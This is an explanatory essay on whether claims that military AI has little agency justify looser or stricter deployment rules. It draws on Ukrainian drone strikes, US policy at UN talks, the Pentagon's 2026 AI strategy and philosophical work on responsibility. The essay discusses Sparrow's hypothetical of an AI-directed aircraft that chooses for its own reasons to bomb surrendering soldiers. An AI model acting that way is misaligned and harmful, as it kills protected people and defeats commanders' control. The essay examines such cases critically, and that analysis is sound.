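# Whether low estimates of machine agency should make military AI deployment looser or stricter

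## What does it mean to say that a military AI system has little agency?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, rank targets, plan operations and steer weapons. They also attach conditions to its use, such as testing a system before it enters service or requiring a person to approve each strike. Arguments about how strict those conditions should be often start from the claim that an AI system has little or no agency, meaning that it pursues no goals of its own. Some people who accept this claim conclude that a military AI system is an ordinary tool that needs few special restrictions, while others conclude that commanders should trust it with less. To judge which conclusion follows, we first need to clarify the claim, starting with a real strike.

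On 6 July 2026, a Russian attack drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. The Insider, citing The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and that onboard software picked the exact target on the last stretch of the flight. The software's makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching them.

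The drone, a Molniya, is closely related to the loitering munition, which Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, describe as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over an area, detect a target with its sensors and explode into it. The evidence that nobody was steering comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the same reporting, the drone had no antenna through which an operator could reach it, no radio signals came from any of the half-dozen drones in the group, and a minicomputer worth a few hundred dollars held terrain images and code for recognising certain kinds of object. Reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed.

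Somebody chose to attack a petrol station in a city, so it would be too generous to call the deaths a pure accident. Still, the drone blew up somewhere its operators had not sent it, and they had no way to call it off after launch. Journalists naturally write that such a drone "picks" its target, but that leaves open whether the drone made a choice at all or was only running a program that was bad at avoiding buildings.

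### Four properties and four systems

People who describe an event like this tend to conflate four properties. Agency here means acting for goals or reasons of one's own. Understanding means grasping what a situation or an order means, not just responding correctly to trained patterns. Autonomy means performing a function without further human input, and it implies neither agency nor understanding. Capability is what a system can do. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a lot of autonomy, but its capability was narrow and uneven. Few people would say it understood what a petrol station is for or had a purpose of its own in going there.

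A landmine has autonomy but almost no other feature of agency. Once a soldier has armed it, it needs no further instruction to explode under whoever steps on it, possibly decades later, but it can only respond to pressure.

A heat-seeking missile has skill. It keeps measuring the direction of a hot engine and correcting its course, so it can follow a turning aircraft that a gunner would miss. It can also follow a burning flare. The missile behaves as though it wanted to reach the engine, yet an engineer can explain every movement without saying that it wants anything.

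Some newer drones in Ukraine work on much the same principle. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a pilot who pointed the camera of a Bumblebee drone at a building, checked with his navigator that it was the right one, and flicked a switch. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the wall of the building, which a person had chosen. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that can itself select and engage targets once someone has activated it.

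A target-ranking program has the reverse pattern, with a lot of capability and no autonomy over the use of force. It may combine more satellite images, intercepted calls and social media posts than any staff could read and give an officer a list of suggested targets, but it doesn't fire weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) classes such programs as decision support, separate from autonomous weapons and swarms, because a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. For example, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, is a serious worry when an officer reads a ranked list but doesn't arise with a mine.

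People disagree most about how much agency language-model agents have. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more of it. An agent built on one receives a goal, works out steps towards it and carries them out with other software. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025) contrasts a chatbot, which suggests the best time to visit Italy, with an agent, which books the flights and hotel and adjusts the itinerary. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project aims to bring AI-assisted planning and automated workflows to military planners. A language-model agent breaks a task into parts, drops a failing plan and gives fluent reasons for what it did. Unlike with a landmine, it at least makes sense to ask whether the agent meant to do what it did. Calling the product an "agent" does not answer that question.

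### What a low estimate claims

A low estimate of machine agency is the view that even impressive AI systems have little or no agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue for this view in full in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. Their benchmark for basic agency is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive, a goal of its own. A machine-learning system optimises an objective that its designers wrote down, so its goal-directedness is, in their view, "more apparent than real". The fuller agency of a mature human also requires setting and ranking one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options, and being able to examine and revise the values behind the choice. They accept that AI systems can have autonomy in the thin sense that distinguishes a self-driving car from a remote-controlled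 one.

One might answer that nobody picks their first goals, since people get theirs from evolution and upbringing much as a model gets its goals from training. Formosa and colleagues come close to this point when they compare current AI systems to people formed by an oppressive upbringing. They argue that such systems lack the ability to criticise the values others have imposed on them. The low estimate therefore depends more on whether a system can adopt its goals as its own than on where those goals came from, and that ability is much harder to test from outside than the goals' origin.

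Some of their arguments are stronger than others. The argument about whose goals a system pursues does not depend on how well the system performs, so no benchmark score will refute it. But their claim that language models are fundamentally reactive and do not adapt to new contexts is an observation about particular products. It fits the chatbots of 2023 better than the agents of 2026, which look things up and change their plans halfway through a job. They also allow that some future system might have limited moral agency without being conscious.

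### Agency without intelligence, and agency by degrees

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word "agency" in the opposite way. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, holds that language models "do not think, reason or understand" but are still agents. Unlike a sea wave, which also affects the world, an AI system can learn to change its effects and improve at a task without any intelligence. On this account, engineers have separated acting successfully from understanding. Floridi's 2023 examples of language model errors, such as a riddle about the only daughter of Laura's mother, are now out of date, but the thesis does not depend on them because it is about systems that succeed. In a later lecture, announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi repeats the thesis and also denies that such systems have intention.

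Floridi and Formosa's group therefore disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. If agency means acting for reasons of one's own, Floridi's estimate is low too. Other philosophers object to using the word so broadly. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, a reply to Floridi, proposes calling something an "agent" only if things can be "up to" it. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act and doesn't examine how that would be possible.

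Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line at all. They name four features that an observer can look for, and say that a system has more agency the more of them it shows, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which it can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world with no person in between;
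- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or look far ahead.

On this scale, a landmine scores high for directness of impact and almost nothing on the other three measures. The homing missile also scores for goal-directedness, because a system only has to act "as if" it had a goal. The ranking program has an objective too, but it affects the world only through an officer. A language-model agent with access to live systems can score high on all four. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but on their account these robots have no agency, because they do a fixed job inside a fixed space.

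Chan's group chose the word "agency" for a practical purpose, to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They insist that a system's agency takes no responsibility away from people, and they say nothing about consciousness or moral agency. A person can therefore rate the same planning agent low by the criteria of Formosa's group and high by those of Chan's group without contradiction. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) brings the two approaches closer by profiling each system on similar features and adding the ability to act for reasons.

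Military writers mostly use plainer language. According to Probasco and Jang's *Military AI* (2025), a dominant interpretation is that an AI system "functions merely as a tool". In its strong form, this view treats everything the system does as wholly the act of the people who build and use it. Probasco and Jang reserve "tool" for systems with a narrow remit. They call a system a coach if it has the discretion to weigh one aim of an operation against another and advise soldiers accordingly, and an enforcer if soldiers are unable to disregard it.

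### Low agency is not low ability

Someone who says that an AI model has no goals of its own and understands nothing can still think it is very capable. In late 2026 the strongest general-purpose models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they work for long stretches alone or in large teams.

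AI has a more mixed record in weapons, partly because the onboard computer is destroyed with the weapon and so has to be cheap. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times in 2025 that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons controlled by skilled humans. But they are improving quickly. Early versions of one firm's add-on module could guide a drone through the last 400 metres of an attack, and by that summer the module could guide one through the last 2,000 metres. The newspaper also reported that year that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. Within a year, Ukrainian investigators were describing a drone called the Molniya, whose operators programmed a destination and left the rest to the software.

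### Control and the conditions on deployment

Control means being able to foresee what a system will do, see what it is doing, and stop or correct it in time. It depends on the people and the circumstances as well as the machine, so an enemy can break it even if the machine has no agency. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that in May 2026 two Ukrainian drones bound for targets in Russia hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia, and that Ukraine's foreign minister blamed Russian electronic warfare.

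Rules for deployment are attempts to secure control, or to limit the damage where control is weak. A rule is looser when it sets fewer conditions and stricter when it sets more. Most of the conditions below appear in the recommendations of Bode and Watts or in the requirements that the US Department of Defense summarises for weapons with autonomous functions. A government can loosen or tighten:

- the tests a system must pass before it enters service, and how closely they resemble real operations;
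- the approvals it needs, and how senior the person is who gives them;
- the area it may cover and the time it may stay active;
- the surroundings in which crews may use it, above all whether civilians live there;
- the targets it may attack, from military equipment only to human beings;
- the techniques its targeting software may use, in particular machine learning, which Bode and Watts would prohibit in the targeting functions of loitering munitions;
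- human authorisation, which may cover each strike, a whole mission or only the launch;
- monitoring, including a live link and the means to abort an attack;
- the training of operators, and how much the state publishes about the control they have.

These can vary independently. Lipa, the Bumblebee's pilot, lost the link in the final seconds but had already authorised an attack on a specific building. The Molniya's operators gave up both the link and the final choice of target over a city. Several of the conditions hardly apply to a target-ranking program, which has no flight time to limit and no warhead to call back. Nearly everything then depends on the testing and on how carefully a person checks the list.

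## Why would a mere tool need fewer restrictions?

Someone who accepts a low estimate of machine agency may wonder what most of these conditions are for. Armies don't require officers to get a panel's approval before using binoculars. If targeting software is also just a tool, though a faster one, the extra approvals and limits seem to guard against a machine with intentions of its own, and on the low estimate no such machine exists.

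### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. An AI system understands nothing and has no purposes of its own.
2. Something without purposes cannot act on its own account.
3. So whatever the system does, the people who build and use it do.
4. So it does what its user intends, which means that commanders control it.
5. So the rules for ordinary weapons are enough, and further restrictions cost time and lives for nothing.

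None of the people discussed below defends the whole argument, though most defend part of it. The first step is the low estimate of machine agency. The second is nearly true by definition, since acting on one's own account just means acting for one's own purposes. The third is also plausible, because when a gunner fires on a town, nobody counts the shell among the attackers.

A system with no purposes of its own can still fail to do what its user wants, because where its behaviour comes from doesn't guarantee that it turns out as intended. A rifle with a bent barrel has no purposes, but it misses what its user aims at. A programmer can write every line of a faulty program without intending the fault.

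A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that low agency makes control easier, though it doesn't guarantee it. A soldier may hide a grudge, panic, or decide halfway through that the war is wrong, and no commander can inspect a soldier's mind in advance. A tool's behaviour depends on its design, inputs and surroundings, all of which people can in principle study. Once engineers find a fault, they can look for it in every copy.

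The claim that mere tools are safe enough to need fewer restrictions is empirical. If it is right, systems without purposes should rarely do things that nobody intended, or testing should usually find the cause before anyone gets hurt. Researchers can check this with accident records and experiments, but not by analyzing the concept of agency.

The conclusion is also weak because the rules for ordinary weapons are not always loose. A laser has no purposes, yet states have prohibited blinding laser weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 cites this precedent in its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). Most states have also renounced anti-personnel mines, which have about as little agency as a weapon can have. Even if every earlier step held, the argument would show only that AI belongs with other weapons, some of which are illegal.

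Some people who want fewer restrictions rely on the doubtful claim that commanders control their tools. Others argue instead that a tool cannot disobey, that delay does more harm than error, or that a human is always responsible for the result.

### Control

The United States has set out the tool view at length in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 the treaty's members adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that governments should not treat such weapons as if they were people when drafting policy. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) cites this principle and adds that the weapons are "tools for human use" however sophisticated they become. It supports the principle on the grounds that people who think of a machine as a person misjudge what it can do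 and may forget that the law of war binds states and people, not machines.

The first reason supports caution at least as much as confidence. An officer who thinks of a drone as an eager young soldier will probably trust it too much.

The diplomats then considered the complaint that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable. They asked whether this was a fact about the weapons or an assumption about how people would use them, and gave the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. US policy classes the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds.

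This is a good argument against rules that consider only the hardware, but it does less to show that commanders are in control, because in the second case the operator lets the missile select the tank. US officials acknowledge this kind of use in the United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), describing weapons that strike targets the commander "did not know of" when activating them. The commander then intends to hit a category of target, such as incoming rockets, and only the weapon's reliability connects that intention to the object it hits. The officials accept such use as lawful "provided that the weapon systems perform with sufficient reliability". They therefore rely on a standard of performance, rather than the weapon's lack of purposes, to ensure that it does what the user intends.

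The same officials want weapons tested before they are fielded, operators trained and certified, and interfaces that operators can readily understand. An earlier US paper for the talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), quotes the Pentagon's aim of minimising failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that operators did not mean to hit. So the US government combines the tool view with a fairly long list of conditions, but at the UN it has mainly resisted adding new international rules.

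Others who deny machine agency do not ask for looser rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the talks that "Machines are tools, and we should take care not to see them as agents". The same statement (CNAS, 2015) described a future without humans in life-and-death decisions as disturbing. Richard Moyes, who wrote the commentary for Article 36, calls the principle against anthropomorphising "probably a useful reminder", and complains that opponents of autonomous weapons break it themselves when they argue, for instance, that a machine will be unable to apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. But that rule is an obligation on people. If campaigners for stricter rules and a government that resists them agree that the machine is not an agent, that shared view can't settle which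 of them is right.

During the 2026 war with Iran, American officials made a simpler claim, that humans make the lethal decisions. Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, says that AI tools sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, had already said in a video that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to the defence technology news site DefenseScoop. In April Cooper told a Pentagon briefing that humans are "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

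Both men were describing who makes the final decision, not asking for looser rules. Their statements don't address how well that person can tell whether the machine's suggestion is right. In the video, Cooper also praised AI for doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days. American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* places the video on the twelfth day of the war, so they had hit an average of roughly 460 targets a day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the worry that humans may rely too much on the system at such speed.

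Cooper's "always" also describes a practice, which commanders can change. A 2024 article in Providence, a magazine on religion and foreign policy, pointed out that Pentagon officials kept promising audiences a human in the loop although department policy required one only for nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it does not define.

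### A tool cannot disobey

Some of the fear of military AI is fear of rebellion, and a low estimate of machine agency weakens that fear. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, the philosopher Robillard (2017) concludes with the "sobering truth" that machines will never conspire against people or suddenly decide to revolt. If a government had written a restriction solely to prevent drones from rebelling, anyone who agreed with Robillard could support removing it.

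Few restrictions on military AI seem to be needed only if the machine is an agent. A live link lets a crew call off an attack when a bus drives into the target area. A limit on flight time matters because people on the ground may move after the crew last looks. Testing can reveal that a sensor confuses tractors with launchers. Even a heat-seeking missile can miss its target by following a flare, without disobeying anyone.

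### The cost of waiting

The version of this argument with the most influence on recent American policy doesn't depend on any view about agency. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. In it he tells senior leaders that moving too slowly is a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

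Hegseth's orders list "blockers" to eliminate, including those in testing, evaluation and certification, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wants the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", a demand that was also part of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. One of the seven flagship projects is to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it).

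Hegseth plainly argues for looser rules in the memorandum. He takes it for granted that some systems will fail to do what people want, and he judges that losing a race would be worse. People who make the tool argument deny that systems will fail in this way, and Hegseth never argues, as they do, that AI is safe because it has no goals or understands nothing. A person who thought AI systems had a great deal of agency could consistently sign the same document.

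The argument against delay is also humanitarian. In their commentaries on the UN principles, US officials point out that automation can make weapons more accurate, that munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves, and that better information can reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence. If a more precise weapon spares bystanders, each month of delay means deaths it could have prevented. Moyes grants that new technology could reduce risk compared with existing weapons, but objects to the suggestion that commanders need it to obey the law, since they can always suspend an attack or decide not to launch it.

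Whether delay is worse than error depends on the system. Waiting a year for software that forecasts demand for spare parts may well be worse than putting up with some bad forecasts, but a single bad error by a drone that chooses targets over a town can outweigh months of delay. People need tests to estimate how often a system goes wrong, but Hegseth counts barriers in testing among the things to clear away. He proposes replacing them with continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators "within days not years". That is a sensible way to improve a forecast, but some of the feedback on a weapon will be reports that it hit people it should not have.

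### Someone always answers

Another argument for ordinary rules is that the law can already hold a person accountable. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that an AI tool's operator and the operator's superiors, not the software, are accountable for whether it is used lawfully. The UN principles likewise state that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether a person can always be held responsible for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name, the responsibility gap, in 2004. It seems fair to blame a machine's maker or operator only if they can foresee and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted, in which case it seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine.

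In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war with a deliberately extreme case. An aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs a column of soldiers who have put down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI does this for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human who did the same would face war crime charges.

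Sparrow then asks who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and once it learns from experience they can neither predict nor control all its choices. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. But if the machine is really choosing its own targets, the commander's orders no longer determine what it does. The machine cannot suffer, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering. Since a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

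A low estimate of agency weakens this argument considerably. Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only if a machine has enough agency that its commander is no longer responsible for what it does, but too little to be blamed itself. Sparrow compares such a machine to child soldiers, who make real decisions without fully understanding what they do. He places existing weapons well below that level of agency, and allows that if "autonomy" only means that people cannot always predict a weapon, the comparison with artillery may be close enough. The commander is then responsible, as the tool view holds. Matthias's gap is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it comes from unpredictability, and a machine can be unpredictable without any agency.

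Robillard denies that there is any troubling responsibility gap. If an autonomous weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, Robillard argues, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, like any other agent in the chain. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people involved, to the extent that they "knew or should have known" about the harm and could have acted otherwise. Where nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally no different from any other unforeseeable equipment failure.

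Sparrow's child soldiers are hard to fit into that either-or, since a child of ten is neither a full agent nor a piece of equipment. For someone who thinks the machine has no agency, Robillard's account of the second case is the relevant one, and it is persuasive about blame. It is less helpful for deciding how strict to be, because the number of "genuine accidents" depends partly on how much an army tests. A failure that nobody could have foreseen after an afternoon of trials might have been obvious after six months of them. If an army tests less, more of its mistakes will look blameless unless someone treats the lack of testing as a fault in itself.

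A reader who commented on Robillard's post added that even if no responsibility gap exists in principle, so many people handle a learning system that investigators may be unable to work out whom to blame.

Robillard does not ask for looser rules. His journal article, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that autonomous weapons are "not morally problematic in principle", which counts against an absolute moral ban. But in the post, he argues that if the weapon is not an agent, a harmful outcome is a reason to look more closely at the organisation of designers and users behind it. He objects to talk of a gap partly because it excuses those people too easily.

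Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, takes a similar view in an article republished by Asia Times. Assaad observes that nobody asks whether a landmine was at fault, and that the federal government, not the automated system, was to blame for the wrongly calculated welfare debts in Australia's Robodebt scandal. A system's faults result from the choices people make at every stage of its life, from planning and design to operation and maintenance. For Assaad, regulating AI weapons therefore means regulating the people who make and use them. This changes whom the rules address but leaves open how strict they should be, and a ban on launching drones over a city, for example, already applies to the officer who would launch them.

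### Command responsibility and the crumple zone

Commanders have long been legally responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known that the subordinate would act unlawfully and did not prevent or punish it (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that this test fits machines badly, because it would be unfair to hold a commander responsible for a weapon's unanticipated acts, and no commander could be liable for failing to punish something that cannot be punished.

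On the tool view, the weapon is not a subordinate. US officials have written that smart weapons, like dumb ones, cannot violate the law of war. A court should therefore ask whether the commander's own decision to use the weapon was lawful. This approach is simpler, and it is probably right on a low estimate of machine agency.

But it narrows what the commander answers for. According to the United States, individuals are responsible for their decisions, others must judge those decisions on the information available at the time, and unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). Suppose a weapon kills a family on a road. The commander relied on test results that looked sound, the testers followed their procedure, and the software encountered a kind of vehicle that was new to it. A human always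 answers for the decision to use a weapon, so there will be an inquiry and officers will have to explain themselves, but it's quite possible that nobody broke the law.

That seems fair to the officers, since nobody should go to prison for what they had no way of knowing. It also means that only the tests and limits that come before the launch, and not the threat of punishment, can prevent such deaths.

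People can also receive too much blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Sparrow worried about the same injustice, that armies would close the responsibility gap by assigning every death to the commanding officer, including deaths the officer could not have prevented.

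### Does answering for a weapon mean controlling it?

People can assign responsibility for a system in writing, but control depends on what somebody can foresee, see and stop. A minister, for example, may answer to parliament when a department's computers lose a million records, but nobody infers that the minister controlled the computers. A paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2019), lists what a human supervisor needs to control an autonomous system: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so. A chain of command does not by itself provide any of these.

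An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a case in which a human makes the final decision but has little time to check the machine's recommendation. An AI model supplied by a coalition partner recommends a target with a stated confidence of 0.94. The partner's analysts, none of whom the Australian commander has met, spent sixteen hours building the intelligence picture behind it. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. No published Australian procedure covers the situation, so the commander improvises one, asks the partner's staff a question and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, and the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

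This officer plainly answers for the strike and could have refused it, but a veto is only part of control. The officer decided whether the weapon would be used, with very little means of checking whether the model had identified the target correctly. Moyes describes such a commander as accountable under the chain of command but "not reasonably responsible for the outcomes". In his view, this happens when an institution authorises a system to operate with too much scope, which makes it a failure of management that better rules could prevent.

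The American position at the UN separates human responsibility from human control. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation insisted in March 2026 that humans remain responsible for lethal decisions, but it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. If being a tool were enough to put a weapon under human control, the US could promise that control without accepting any further restriction.

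The delegation refused on the grounds that a fixed standard would ignore differences between missions and constrain American forces but not their adversaries. Other governments feared that the word would come to mean constant supervision. The automatic transcript of that autumn's talks in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Singapore's delegate giving the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could usefully step in.

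The Red Cross delegate answered that the law requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. An air-defence gun that fires only at fast incoming objects, in a closed area, for an hour, could meet that standard without direct control. The standard would be much harder to meet with a drone that is free to choose its targets in a city.

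Campaigners put control before responsibility, the reverse of the tool argument. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the March session, holds that humans can be meaningfully responsible only where they have meaningful control. On that view, a government that wants someone to be accountable must first secure human control. The experts' final report affirmed that complying with the law requires both human control and human judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), although Russia and the United States had weakened the text. In November the treaty's members agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

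The best argument for linking the two ideas is that responsibility creates an incentive. An officer who expects to be held responsible for a weapon has good reason to ask how it performed in trials, and to reject it if nobody knows. US officials use similar reasoning when they recommend rigorous testing and training as ways to promote accountability. But the incentive only works on someone with the time to ask and the authority to refuse. The commander with ninety seconds had the authority but almost no time, while a procurement official with a year to decide has both, as long as nobody has waived the tests.

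## Why would a system that understands nothing need more restrictions?

A sensible commander gives detailed orders to a subordinate who doesn't understand an operation's purpose, and supervises them closely. Someone who believes that AI understands nothing can infer that a military AI system should be treated the same way and given less freedom than a competent corporal.

One argument for more restrictions is that no order covers everything that may happen, so whoever carries it out has to fill the gaps. A person who knows the purpose of the order can usually do that sensibly. If a system doesn't understand the purpose, people have to make up for that beforehand by restricting where it may operate, for how long and against what.

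### Mission command

U.S. Army doctrine relies heavily on subordinates' understanding. *ADP 6-0* (2019) sets out an approach called mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what result to achieve and why, and leaves the method to them. If the order stops making sense, they should try to reach the commander. If they can't, or if an opportunity is about to pass, they "must depart from their orders" and act on the commander's intent.

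The Army's example comes from July 1943, when high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups tore down communication lines, set up roadblocks and ambushed any enemy forces they found. Some German reports overstated their numbers tenfold. The plan was useless by then, but the men knew they were there to protect the seaborne landing behind them.

An attack drone without a radio link also has to carry on alone. The paratroopers could do so safely because their commanders had made sure in advance that they understood the purpose of the drop. The drone operates alone because an enemy jammed its link or its manufacturer built it without an antenna, and neither helps it understand the purpose of its mission.

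The Army lists seven principles of mission command, and a system without understanding can meet some of them. Competence is the easiest to meet, because testers can measure how well a system does a defined task. Mission orders state the result but not the method, and a language-model agent, unlike a heat-seeking missile, can work from such orders. Risk acceptance is mostly the commander's job. The Army distinguishes it from gambling, which it defines as risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome. By that definition, a commander who sends out a barely tested system is gambling.

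The other four principles are harder for a machine to meet. Shared understanding and the commander's intent are supposed to guide people when events don't follow the plan. An autonomous weapon usually has a target profile instead, such as the shape and heat of a tank, which matches equally well when the crew is trying to surrender. Disciplined initiative requires a subordinate to notice that an order no longer fits and judge whether a new action would serve the commander's purpose without disrupting what everyone else is doing. Mutual trust depends on character and commitment as well as competence. On a low estimate of machine agency, a system has neither character nor commitment, so the commander can rely only on its record.

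Commanders can't see inside a corporal's head, so they judge understanding by what the corporal says and does. A corporal's sensible answer about the purpose of a mission is good evidence of how that corporal will behave in a new situation, because people resemble one another. The Army lets hastily assembled units trust one another to some extent because they also share training and a common language for operations. A language-model agent can restate a commander's intent fluently and revise a plan to suit it, but the same answer from an agent is weaker evidence of how it will behave. Whether the agent really understood its orders would hardly matter to the commander if it reliably departed from them whenever a good officer would, but it would have to do so even in situations that nobody has tested.

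Mission command supports restrictions, but only in proportion to what the system has to judge. The Army tells commanders to set the level of control according to factors such as training, trust, shared understanding and how legally or ethically ambiguous the situation is. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, applies a similar idea to AI, proposing more latitude for systems that sort intelligence and immediate human evaluation and approval for those that designate or engage targets.

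### Distinction and proportionality

The law of war gives a second reason for restrictions. Neil Davison of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in SafeGround's *Stay In Command* (2025) that attackers must respect both proportionality and distinction, the rule that they may attack only legitimate military targets.

A sensor can often recognise a warship from its radar signature, but it is much harder to tell whether a person with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer guarding goats, or a wounded soldier who has given up.

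The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots could not tell civilians from combatants. Their sensors were too poor, nobody had a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could put into code, and robots lacked the common sense to read a situation. Sharkey also separated an easy proportionality problem, choosing the munition that will do the least damage around a target, from a hard one, deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths. Software can handle the first, but the second requires weighing lives against a military advantage that has no agreed unit.

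Image recognition has improved greatly since 2012, so the complaint about sensors is much weaker now. The other two have held up better, because a sharper camera doesn't show what a commander hopes to gain from destroying a bridge, or whether that gain is worth the lives of the family crossing it.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. Even a machine that always produced the right answer would not have made the judgement the law requires, much as software that predicted every verdict correctly would not have held a trial. This argument depends on a contested reading of the law, and it may not persuade someone who cares only about how many civilians die.

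Both arguments are open to Moyes's complaint that opponents of autonomous weapons treat the machine as if it were the one obeying the law. ICRC (2021) avoids this by stating that the weapon's users, not the weapon, must comply with the rules. Complying is difficult because the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. Between launch and impact, a person can surrender, or a truck's cargo can change from shells to flour.

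The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says a commander must assess in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, over the whole area and period in which it is active. There are few possible strikes to assess if the weapon searches for warship radars for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea. If it searches for trucks for six hours over a populated district, the commander would have to consider every truck on every road, including the ones that soldiers abandon and farmers borrow. The commander can only make this assessment if somebody has limited the targets, area and time beforehand.

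The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. It would allow others under human supervision, with limits on targets, duration, area and surroundings.

A related worry is that a system without understanding may not be able to tell when it has left the conditions it was built for, whereas a puzzled soldier can stop and radio for advice. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, contrasts older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot, whose rules engineers wrote and can trace, with machine-learning systems, whose behaviour outside their training conditions is not reliably predictable. Engineers can add software that flags unfamiliar inputs and hands the decision to a person, but that software can miss some of them, and a drone without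 an antenna can't contact anyone.

### The landmine

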